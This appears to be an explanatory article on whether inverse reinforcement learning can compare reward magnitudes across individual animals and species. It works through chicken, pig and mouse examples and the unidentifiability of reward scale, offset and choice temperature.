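# Comparing reward magnitudes across individual animals and species

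## What does it mean to compare two animals' rewards?

Comparing rewards across animals means judging whether one animal gains more from a change than another animal loses. Researchers can observe which outcomes an animal seeks or avoids and assign numbers that describe its preferences, but those numbers describe only that animal. Watching a chicken and a pig separately does not show how one unit on the chicken's scale compares with one unit on the pig's.

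People who look after animals have to make such comparisons anyway. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes a zoo manager who can afford only one renovation, either new logs for a tank of ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. The manager wants to spend the money where it raises welfare most, so they have to compare the benefit to the lion with the benefit to the ten fish. Charities face the same kind of problem when they choose between campaigns for different species.

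Work on artificial intelligence has added another reason to ask what it means to compare animals' rewards. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that an AI system built only on human wishes would protect animals only as far as humans turned out to care about them, and that the system's goals should therefore include animals' interests directly. To identify those interests, Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, suggests giving AI systems raw behavioural and physiological data, and mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, as one way to analyse the data. Ziesche separates "value extraction", finding out what each being values, from "value aggregation", combining the results, and leaves open how to combine the values of humans and all other animals. Any system that serves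 more than one animal has to combine their values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training models on synthetic documents to make them more compassionate towards animals, but a model trained this way would still have to decide how to divide a shared budget between hens and pigs.

### From behaviour to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning models an animal as making one decision after another. A *state* is a situation the animal can be in, and an *action* is something it can do there. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The animal's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, it uses to pick an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, such that the animal acts as if it were maximising the total over time.

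Later rewards usually count for less in that total. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead counts as 8.1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for what a policy is worth to an animal that starts in state s:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

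Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The best policy is the one with the highest V.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by starting with optimal behaviour and searching for rewards that explain it. One use they proposed was to work out what a "natural system", such as an animal, is optimising. The method takes the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a record of what the animal did, and returns a reward for each state, or for each action in each state. Many later versions don't assume optimal behaviour, only that the animal takes better actions more often than worse ones.

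In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) applied a version of the method to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. At each node a mouse could stay, go left, go right or turn back. Two groups of ten mice roamed the maze for seven hours, and each mouse made over a hundred trips from its home port. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one corridor. Because a mouse's thirst changes during the night, they let the rewards change too. For the thirsty mice they recovered one map of rewards for water and another for home, without building into the model the assumption that thirsty mice want to drink. They also note that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so it is impossible to infer that constant from the data.

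The method can also work where the experimenter offers no reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice exploring an open arena and found that these correlated with recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. A correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, so multiplying every inferred reward by ten would not change it. Even a close match with dopamine therefore does not establish the size of the unit.

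### A chicken, a pig and one budget

Suppose a farm keeps one chicken and one pig, and someone has inferred each animal's reward in four kinds of housing. The housing and the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Chicken's housing | Chicken's reward | Pig's housing | Pig's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cage | 0 | Single stall | 0 |
| Cage with perch and nest box | 1 | Group pen, bare floor | 4 |
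| Barn floor with litter | 3 | Group pen with straw | 6 |
| Barn with outdoor run | 4 | Outdoor paddock | 10 |

The farm's budget is fixed. The chicken now has the barn with the outdoor run, and the pig has the single stall. The farmer could move money from the chicken to the pig, which would raise the pig's reward from 0 to 4 and lower the chicken's from 4 to 1. Would that be an improvement?

The pig's gain of 4 is in pig units and the chicken's loss of 3 is in chicken units, so we can't simply subtract them to get a net gain of 1. Browning compares the situation to measuring in centimetres and inches, which we know how to convert. We have no conversion formula for the animals' units. The *exchange rate*, w, is the number of pig units that match one chicken unit. The chicken's loss is then 3w pig units, and for someone who wants the larger total, the move is an improvement if w is below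 4/3 and a mistake if w is above it. Subtracting 3 from 4 assumes that w is 1, and the table contains no evidence for that value or any other.

When scores are added together, those on a large scale can determine the result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ethical theories in place of animals. A firefighting robot must choose between two rooms. It gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% to a duty-based theory, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room, even though the theory it almost fully accepts favors the left. Szabo and colleagues object to this result even though they assume that the two theories' scores are on a common scale. Animal rewards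 that are inferred separately have no common scale, so the animal with the bigger numbers could determine every sum just because of how somebody happened to write its reward table.

### Reward, preference, welfare and moral weight

Treating the pig's "+4" as a moral reason to move the money requires several inferences. The reward is a number in a model of behaviour, and being able to model an animal this way doesn't show that it feels anything. For example, Ashwood and colleagues cite earlier work that used inverse reinforcement learning to describe how the worm *C. elegans* moves in response to temperature. One can accept that description without deciding whether the worm feels anything.

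A preference concerns what the animal would choose. The chicken's rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 4 give the order of its preferences and also their proportions, since the step from 1 to 3 is twice the step from 0 to 1. If the chicken maximises expected reward, it is indifferent between a certain cage with a perch (1) and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the barn floor (3) and a two-in-three chance of the bare cage (0), because a third of 3 is 1. It would still be indifferent if all its rewards were doubled. The chicken's preferences therefore determine the proportions, but whoever assigns the numbers decides their absolute size.

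Welfare is how well or badly life goes for the animal. Browning takes it to consist of conscious feelings, pleasant and unpleasant, and treats preferences as evidence about those feelings. Other accounts add the satisfaction of preferences, biological functioning or natural living. Preferences are imperfect evidence, since individuals can want junk food or drugs that are bad for them, and Ziesche mentions animals that lick and scratch their own wounds. For humans, philosophers often address this problem by asking what a person would want if fully informed and rational. Browning doubts that this works for an otter, because an ideally rational otter would be so unlike a real one that its wishes would be a poor guide to what the real one wants. How much reward and welfare differ in animals is an empirical question, but they could differ in any species, so an exchange rate between animals' rewards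 may not hold for their welfare.

Moral weight is how much an animal's welfare should count in a decision. Browning separates this from the empirical question of how much welfare each animal has, though on utilitarian views an individual's moral weight depends almost entirely on its capacity for welfare. On other views, a relationship with the animal or some capacity besides feeling can also matter. A farmer who raised the chicken by hand might agree that the pig would gain more welfare than the chicken would lose but still refuse to move the money, and better measurements of either animal would not settle that disagreement.

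### Unit, level and zero comparisons

Even once we have chosen to compare welfare, "comparing two animals" can mean different things. Szabo and colleagues describe three kinds of comparison from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individuals' preferences or welfare into one ranking. Below, u(x) is an individual's welfare in situation x.

A *unit comparison* concerns the sizes of gains and losses. "The pig gains twice as much from leaving the stall as the chicken loses by giving up its run" is a unit comparison. In symbols:

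[u_pig(pen) − u_pig(stall)] / [u_chicken(run) − u_chicken(cage)] = 2

A *level comparison* concerns who is better off, as in "the chicken in the barn is at least as well off as the pig in the stall", or u_chicken(barn) ≥ u_pig(stall). A *zero comparison* compares one individual's state with neutral, as in "the pig in the stall is worse off than neutral", or u_pig(stall) < 0.

Someone who adds up welfare only needs to compare the two animals' units to answer the budget question. The same two animals exist whichever way the farmer decides, so only the changes in their welfare matter. If we add 100 to every number on the chicken's list, its drop from 4 to 1 becomes a drop from 104 to 101, which is still a loss of 3. If we multiply every number by 100 instead, the loss becomes 300. We can therefore be wrong about where the chicken's scale starts and still get the right answer, as long as we have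 the size of the units right.

Level comparisons matter to someone who wants to help the worst-off animal first. By convention, 0 in each of the table's lists marks the worst of the four conditions for that animal, so the shared 0 doesn't mean that the caged chicken and the stalled pig are equally badly off. A unit comparison wouldn't settle this either, since we can know that the pig stands to gain more than the chicken would lose without knowing which of them is worse off today.

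Decisions about how many animals to keep and whether to kill them need a zero comparison. Suppose the farmer could keep one extra hen in the cage with a perch, where her reward is 1. On a view that adds up welfare, an extra life above neutral is a gain and one below neutral is a loss. Subtracting 2 from every reward on the hen's list gives −2, −1, 1 and 2. Her choices between the four kinds of housing stay the same, but the extra hen now counts as −1 instead of +1. The constant no longer cancels, because she exists under only one of the farmer's options. Similarly, whether a painless death takes something good from a pig or spares it something bad depends on whether the rest of its life would have been above or below neutral. To weigh extra hens against better housing for a pig, the farmer also needs a unit comparison to convert between the two species.

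### The same problem with two hens

This also applies to animals of the same species. Browning imagines giving two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, some yabbies (Australian crayfish) and scoring their calls and changes in heart rate. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. We can't tell from the scores whether Paddy enjoys the food more, or Sneezy enjoys it just as much but shows it less.

Suppose one hen's rewards for four kinds of housing are 0, 1, 3 and 4, and another's for the same four are 0, 2, 6 and 8. If each hen always picks the option with the highest expected reward, the two will make identical choices, even between gambles. The second hen may care twice as much about where she lives, or the two may care equally and their rewards may be in different units. If the barn has room for only one of them, we can't tell from their choices which would gain more from the place.

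Most people would treat the two hens alike, and they have some reason to, because the hens have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. Welfare scientists make the same assumption whenever they house two groups of hens differently and compare the results. The assumption doesn't come from what these two hens chose, and it has less support when one of the animals is a pig.

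## Why does behaviour leave the scale and the zero open?

One hen gets rewards of 0, 1, 3 and 4 from four kinds of housing, and another gets 0, 2, 6 and 8 from the same four. If both always choose what is best for them, they make the same choices. A few lines of algebra are enough to prove that no study of those choices, even a longer one with mazes or trick doors, can then tell the hens apart.

### When a policy is optimal

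Ng and Russell found a condition that holds exactly when a policy is the best one for a given reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table whose row for each state gives the chances of reaching every possible next state if the animal takes action a, so each row adds up to 1. P_π is the same kind of table for an animal that follows its policy π. Its row for each state is copied from the table for the action that π picks there. γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any table it multiplies unchanged.

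The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is shorthand for an endless sum:

R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …

P_πR is the expected reward one step later, P_π²R is the expected reward two steps later, and so on. The sum is therefore the list of values V(s), one for each state. Multiplying that list by P_π gives the average value of the next state if the animal follows the policy, and multiplying by P_a gives the average if the animal takes action a once. The condition requires that, in every state, the next state under the policy is at least as valuable, on average, as the next state after any other action.

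Suppose a pig can walk freely between a stall with reward 0 and a straw pen with reward 6, and γ is 0.9. It walks to the pen and stays there. The pen is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 6 + … = 60, and the stall is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. From either place, the pig's policy leads to the pen and the other action leads to the stall, which is worth 6 less, so the policy is optimal.

### Why multiplying and adding change nothing

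If we multiply both of the pig's rewards by 10, the values become 600 and 540. The difference becomes 60, which is still positive, so the same policy is still optimal. This holds in any environment. The condition multiplies R by a fixed table of numbers, so multiplying R by a positive number α multiplies the whole left side by α without changing any signs. A negative α would reverse the animal's preferences, so behaviour leaves the scale open only to positive multiples.

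Adding 5 to both rewards makes them 5 and 11. The pen is then worth 110 and the stall 5 + 0.9 × 110 = 104. Both values have risen by 50, so the difference is still 6. In general, an animal that collects an extra c at every step gains c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), wherever it starts. Because each row of P_π and P_a adds up to 1, the average value of the next state rises by c/(1 − γ) whichever action the animal takes, so the increase cancels in the subtraction. Amin and Singh prove this slightly differently. They write v for what the constant contributes to the left side, show that v = γv, and conclude that v must be 0 because γ is less than 1.

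Putting the two steps together gives:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹(αR + c) = α(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R

This argument holds for any transition probabilities, so R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Amin and Singh also prove the converse for rewards that depend only on the state. If two reward functions have the same optimal policies in every such environment, they become identical when each is shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). An observer who had watched an animal behave optimally in every possible environment would know its reward function up to scale and offset, and could learn nothing more about it from the animal's choices.

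### What more experiments can find out

Nobody observes an animal in every environment, and observing it in just one reveals much less about its rewards. In the stall-and-pen example, the difference between the two values always equals the difference between the two rewards. The pig's behaviour is therefore optimal for stall and pen rewards of 0 and 6, 0 and 1, or −3 and 50. It is even optimal for 0 and 0, because the pen is then as good as the stall.

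Amin and Singh separate two reasons for this uncertainty. *Experimental unidentifiability* comes from observing too little behaviour, and observing the animal in a well-chosen new environment can reduce it. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the scale, the offset and the possibility that the animal is indifferent to everything, and no experiment removes it.

They illustrate the difference with an agent in a grid of squares with walls. The agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Rearranging the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In another layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives some idea of the relative size of the two rewards.

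An experimenter with complete control over the environment could measure these proportions to any precision. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. Each experiment can test many states at once and halves the range in which each state's switching point can lie. The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept.

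The chicken in the farm example would switch from the barn floor to a gamble with a 75% chance of the outdoor run and the bare cage as the other outcome. It would switch from the cage with a perch at a 25% chance of the run. The pig would switch from the bare group pen at a 40% chance of the outdoor paddock, and from the pen with straw at 60%. These percentages are all we can learn about the two animals from this procedure.

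Amin and Singh also simulated a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 10 by 10 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants they tried was off by more than 5 on its worst square. They used several mazes to learn that the five squares were each worth a tenth of the best one. By their theorem, though, no set of mazes could show that the best square was worth 10 and not 20. The 10 has to come from the upper limit on rewards, which the algorithm takes as given.

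### One animal or two

Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability "in some ways superficial" and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They are right if we only want to predict a single animal's behaviour, because we'll predict the same choices in any new barn whether we write the pig's rewards as 0, 4, 6 and 10 or as 0, 40, 60 and 100.

Rescaling one animal's rewards can change the result once we add two animals' rewards together. Suppose that if the farmer spends the money on the chicken, the chicken's reward is 4 and the pig's is 0, for a total of 4. If the farmer moves the money to the pig, the chicken's reward is 1 and the pig's is 4, for a total of 5, so the move looks like an improvement. If we double the chicken's rewards, the total is 8 before the move and 6 after it, so the move looks like a mistake, although we'd expect the chicken to behave the same as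 before. Doubling both animals' rewards would not have changed which option has the higher total. But the proof lets us rescale each animal's rewards separately, and nothing in either animal's choices requires us to use the same factor for both. Their choices therefore don't give us a conversion rate like the one between dollars and cents.

The missing information is the exchange rate w, which has to be below 4/3 for the move to be an improvement. Suppose two researchers agree about the proportions within each animal's list, but one believes that w is 1 and the other that it is 2. They disagree about what the farmer should do, but they make the same predictions about each animal's behaviour in every experiment. No result can therefore favour either researcher, or change how confident anyone should be that w is below 4/3.

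Observing choices could change researchers' view of w if they already believed that the size of an animal's rewards goes together with the pattern of its choices, for instance that animals with more finely graded preferences also feel more strongly. But they would need other evidence for that belief. Rescaling both lists to run from 0 to 1 would also produce a value for w, but Amin and Singh use that form only as a standard way of writing a reward function, and whether it weighs animals fairly is an ethical question. Models with random choice don't have quite the same gap, because researchers can measure rewards against the randomness, but they then have to say what a unit of randomness is worth in each animal.

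### The offset and the number of animals

The offset cancels out of the farmer's budget question, but not out of a choice between different numbers of animals. Suppose the farmer can keep either one pig in the bare group pen, with a reward of 4, or three chickens in cages with perches, with a reward of 1 each. To set aside the question of units, let w be 1. The pig's total is 4 and the chickens' is 3, so someone who wants the larger total keeps the pig. If we add 1 to every number on the chicken's list, the chickens' total rises to 6, and the same person keeps the chickens. Adding any constant greater than 1/3 changes the answer.

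The pig's list also has an arbitrary constant, b. If the chicken's constant is c, the comparison is between 4 + b for the pig and 3w(1 + c) for the chickens. Optimal behaviour doesn't reveal b, c or w. An error of 0.1 per bird in placing the zero changes the total by 0.3 for three chickens and by 3,000 for a flock of 30,000. The constant also adds up over time, so it matters for decisions about how long animals live as well as how many there are.

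### Could an animal show its zero by leaving?

The proof for constants relies on each row of the tables adding up to 1, which means the animal always goes on to a further state and collects the constant there. In many reinforcement learning models, the agent can instead end the episode and receive nothing more, so a constant does affect behaviour.

Suppose a pig is in a room where its reward is −1 per step, and leaving through a door ends the trial. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying forever is worth −10 and leaving is worth 0, so the pig leaves. If we add 2 to the reward per step in the room, staying is worth +10 and the pig stays. It seems, then, that we could learn whether the room is better or worse than neutral by opening the door.

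But a real pig that walks out of the room goes back to its home pen. We can model this by adding a state called "outside" that leads only to itself. The rows then add up to 1 again, Amin and Singh's theorem applies, and adding a constant to the reward in every state, including "outside", doesn't change behaviour. The constant made a difference earlier only because the modeller had fixed the reward outside at 0. The pig's choice shows how the room compares with where it expects to go next, so it will stay in a bad room if its home pen is worse, or leave a good room for somewhere better.

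Death is the only exit that doesn't lead to another situation, such as the home pen. If an animal understood that death would end all its rewards, and weighed this against the rest of its life, we could infer from its choices how that life compares with being dead. We would still have to assume that being dead counts as neutral, which many people would accept. The assumption about what the animal understands is much harder to defend. A pig that struggles at slaughter may be trying to escape pain or a frightening place, and it would have reason to do so whether the rest of its life was going to be good or bad. An animal that suffers and never seeks death may not know that death would end the suffering. So although ending an episode is an exception to the mathematics, it doesn't give us a practical way to find an animal's zero.

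### Rewards that depend on the last step

So far each reward has belonged to a state. A pig's reward might also depend on what it has just done, for example if it enjoys getting out of a stall. This makes the reward function harder to pin down. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, known as its *potential*. Then change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

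R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called *potential shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policies the same whatever the transition probabilities are, because the added terms cancel along any path. Each step adds γ times the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step, discounted by a further factor of γ, subtracts the same amount. Over an endless path, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, which the animal can't change.

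The stall and the straw pen show how much difference this can make. Suppose each step's reward initially depends only on where the pig starts the step, γ stays at 0.9, and the stall has a potential of 0 and the pen a potential of 60.

| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the stall | 0 | 0 |
| Walks from stall to pen | 0 | 54 |
| Stays in the pen | 6 | 0 |
| Walks from pen to stall | 6 | −54 |

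A pig that starts in the stall, walks to the pen and stays there gets a discounted total of 54 under both reward functions. Under the original function it benefits from every step it spends on straw, while under the shaped one the whole benefit comes from walking in. Both functions predict the same choices. But if the farmer has to choose housing for piglets that will only ever know one kind, the pen is better by 6 per step under the original rewards and no better than the stall under the shaped ones. The two functions also differ in their proportions within a single animal, which a change of scale and offset alone would have preserved.

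Adding a constant to every reward is the special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. Testing the animal in new mazes doesn't rule out the other cases, because shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged for all transition probabilities as long as the discount factor stays the same, and an experimenter can't set a pig's discount factor. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the state. This seems reasonable for warmth, but less so for the relief of getting out of a stall.

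Economists who infer preferences from choices usually deal with the problem by convention. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to choose one "anchor action" in each state and set its reward to 0. In a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the model assumes the payoff from doing so. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, the anchor determines a single reward function. Kang describes it as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. For a pig, the analyst might choose lying still as the anchor. This would give definite numbers, but only by assuming that lying on concrete and lying on straw are equally rewarding. That assumption does no harm when predicting what the pig will do, but treating it as a finding about the pig's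 welfare would be a serious mistake.

### When the model of the animal is wrong

Skalse and Abate use the term *partial identifiability* for cases where several reward functions fit the same behaviour. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and one further kind of change. This last change is possible when an action has an uncertain result. Only the average reward across the possible results affects the choice, so the reward for one result can rise if the reward for another falls to compensate.

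If a door opens onto food half the time and onto an empty room the other half, the average reward is 5 whether we assign 10 to the food and 0 to the empty room or the reverse. A hen's use of the door therefore can't show which assignment is right. Choosing the wrong one is harmless while the odds stay equal. But if the chance of food rises to 90%, the average becomes 9 under the first assignment and 1 under the second, and an analyst who wrongly chose the second might predict that the hen will avoid a door she now likes more than before.

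Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition probabilities, however slight, can cause errors of this kind. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, if the animal's actions affect where it goes. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies in the same order and 1 is the largest distance possible. Two reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well in one environment can be up to 1 apart in another. In the door example, a slight change in the odds matters if the rewards are extreme. Rewards of −990 for the food and 1,000 for the empty room also average 5 at equal odds, but at 51% food they average −14.9. Such rewards may be implausible for a hen, but her use of the door at equal odds doesn't rule them out. Applying laboratory results on hens to a farm also involves a change of environment.

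These problems arise even if the researcher has the right *behavioural model*, meaning the rule that connects an animal's rewards to what it does. Without such a rule, the researcher can't even tell which outcomes are good. A pig that always picks the best option under the rewards R behaves exactly like a pig that always picks the worst option under −R. We dismiss the second possibility because we have other reasons to think animals mostly pursue what they want. Learning the rule from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Skalse and Abate, proved that an algorithm that learns the rule and the rewards together, and favours simple explanations, always has some degenerate solutions available.

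The harm a wrong model does depends on what is wrong with it. According to Skalse and Abate, a model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. A common alternative assumes that the animal chooses at random but favours better actions, with a temperature parameter that sets how random its choices are. An analyst who uses this model and gets only the temperature wrong still ranks policies correctly, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. If the analyst only wants to know which policy is best, it's enough that the animal takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.

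A wrong discount factor can distort even the ratios within one animal. Suppose a pig is indifferent between a small treat now and a large treat three steps later. An analyst who assumes that γ is 0.9 divides by 0.9³ and concludes that the large treat is worth 1.37 times as much as the small one. If the pig's γ is really 0.7, the large treat is worth 2.92 times as much. Skalse and Abate prove that, even when the assumed and true discount factors are almost equal, the error isn't guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on their scale, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that a typical animal study has an error that large. But the standard models assume a constant γ, and Skalse and Abate point to research suggesting that people and many other animals discount hyperbolically. A reward then loses value quickly over the first short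 delay and more slowly after that, a pattern that no single γ can describe.

The farmer's threshold of 4/3 is the pig's gain of 4 divided by the chicken's loss of 3, so its accuracy depends on the two reward lists. If a wrong discount factor had led the analyst to assign the group pen a reward of 4 instead of the correct 2, with the paddock still at 10, the true threshold would be 2/3. Even a farmer who knew that w was exactly 1 would then mistakenly move the money to the pig by relying on the 4/3 threshold.

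## What unit are published reward estimates for animals in?

Animals don't always pick the option they like best. A pig that prefers straw will sometimes lie down on bare concrete. Most of the models that researchers now fit to animal behaviour treat choice as partly random, and this randomness is used to set the unit of reward. In most of these models, one unit is the difference in reward that makes an animal choose the better of two options about 73% of the time. The unit is defined separately for each animal, so it doesn't establish whether a one-unit difference matters as much to a chicken as to a pig.

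### Measuring rewards against choice noise

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what an observer can learn from an agent that chooses this way. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is λ times the *entropy* of its policy, a number that is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and highest if it takes every action equally often. The best policy for such an agent gives each action a in state s the probability:

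π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)

Q(s,a) is the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, exp(x) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, and the sum runs over all the actions available in s. Researchers call this rule the *softmax* and λ the temperature. When λ is close to 0, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when λ is very large, it takes all available actions about equally often.

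To get from choices back to rewards, we take the natural logarithm of both sides. If v(s) stands for λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ), which is also the value of being in state s, the result is λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). We then write Q(s,a) out as f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′), where f is the reward and T(s′|s,a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and rearrange:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′) + v(s)

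An observer with a long enough record can find the policy π by counting how often the animal takes each action, but cannot observe v. Cao and colleagues prove that for every possible v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, much as potential shaping does for an animal that always chooses optimally.

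More data can close this gap. Cao and colleagues show that if we observe the animal under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, we can recover its rewards "up to a constant". That sounds as if only the zero remained open and the scale had been found. But they assume that the observer already knows λ. If we double λ and v in the formula, every reward doubles and the policy stays the same. This works for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, so neither new mazes nor longer delays would reveal the doubling. Dividing the formula by λ makes this easier to see:

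f(s,a)/λ = log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a)v(s′)/λ + v(s)/λ

We can estimate f/λ from the data, which is the reward f divided by the animal's own choice noise λ. To get f, we need a separate estimate of λ.

Many papers never mention λ because their models set it to 1. According to Cao and colleagues, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, is equivalent to setting λ to 1. The reward estimates from these methods are therefore in units of the animal's own noise.

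### Two mice, water and shelter

Suppose a mouse can enter a room with water or a room with shelter, and the experimenter puts it back at the start after either choice. Both choices lead to the same next state, so the terms with v cancel when we subtract one reward from the other:

f(water) − f(shelter) = λ log[π(water)/π(shelter)]

The logarithm on the right is the *log-odds* of choosing water. Mouse A picks water 88% of the time, so its log-odds are log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Mouse B picks it 73% of the time, which gives log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Water is therefore better than shelter by 2λ for mouse A and by 1λ for mouse B, where λ is each mouse's own temperature. The table shows three possible pairs of values for the two temperatures.

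| λ for mouse A | λ for mouse B | Advantage of water for A | Advantage of water for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three rows predict 88% and 73%. Mouse A may want water twice as much as mouse B, want it equally but choose half as noisily, or want it half as much but choose much less noisily. With another ten thousand trials, we could estimate the percentages more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which row is correct.

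Noise in a mouse's choices does help in comparing rewards within that mouse. If mouse A also picks food over shelter 95% of the time, the log-odds are about 3, so food's advantage over shelter is one and a half times water's advantage over shelter, whatever A's temperature is. A mouse that always chose optimally would have picked food and water over shelter every time, and the experimenter would have needed gambles to find this ratio.

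Some researchers fix a reward instead of the temperature, so the temperature has to be estimated. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that forages at two boxes and defined one food reward as 1. In that unit, the simulated animal's reward was −0.3 for pressing the button to open a box, −0.2 for each step of travel and 0.2 for resting in the middle. For our two mice, defining water's advantage over shelter as 1 gives the middle row of the table, with temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Setting both temperatures to 1 gives the top row. Both rows describe the same choices and differ only in convention, so the top row does not prove that mouse A is thirstier.

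### What the animal studies compared

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) studied fed and starved *C. elegans* worms on surfaces that were warmer at one end. Ashwood and colleagues then studied thirsty and non-thirsty mice in a labyrinth, and two other groups have since reanalysed data from that experiment. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumed that a mouse could switch abruptly between goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also let the rewards depend on where the mouse had just been. The newest of these papers, *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), infers separate rewards for animals that forage together.

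| Study | Animals and data | Unit of reward | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Fed and starved worms, 80–150 per test, on three temperature gradients | Cost of departing from passive movement | Which temperatures each group seeks, and how it gets there |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Two cohorts of 10 mice, 200 and 207 maze trajectories | Choice noise, absorbed into the reward weights | Which places each cohort values, and when |
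| Zhu and colleagues | The same two cohorts, and 9 mice with two water spouts | Choice noise, with no temperature in the model | Strategies, and when mice switch between them |
| Ke and colleagues | 10 thirsty mice in the maze, 238 trajectories, and mice in an empty arena, 159 trajectories | Choice noise, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | The pattern of rewards under each goal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leaders and followers in a social foraging task | Choice noise, absorbed into an assumed temperature | How rewards depend on place and on the other animal |

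The worm study has a slightly different unit from the others. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, and tracked them for an hour on gradients centred on 17, 20 or 23°C. In their model, a worm follows the path set by inertia by default and incurs a penalty for departing from it. The chance of moving to a given state is proportional to its chance under inertia multiplied by exp(v), where v is the state's value. If one state's value is one unit higher than another's, the odds of the worm moving to the first rather than the second are therefore about 2.7 times what they would be under inertia alone.

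They found that fed worms head for 20°C and use both the temperature and its rate of change, while starved worms avoid 20°C and use only the temperature. We can use the two value functions to compare how strongly a fed worm wants to reach 20°C with how strongly a starved worm wants to get away from it only if we assume that changing course is as undesirable for one as for the other.

Ashwood and colleagues state that they leave out the temperature because the scale of the reward weights already contains it, with larger weights producing more predictable choices. For the thirsty mice, the reward for water starts high and falls during a trip through the maze, while the reward for home rises and overtakes it after about six seconds. More noise can't explain that crossover, because changing the temperature scales all the differences between rewards by the same factor and never reverses their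 order. But the model can't distinguish a mouse that becomes more careless as it tires from one to which every place matters less.

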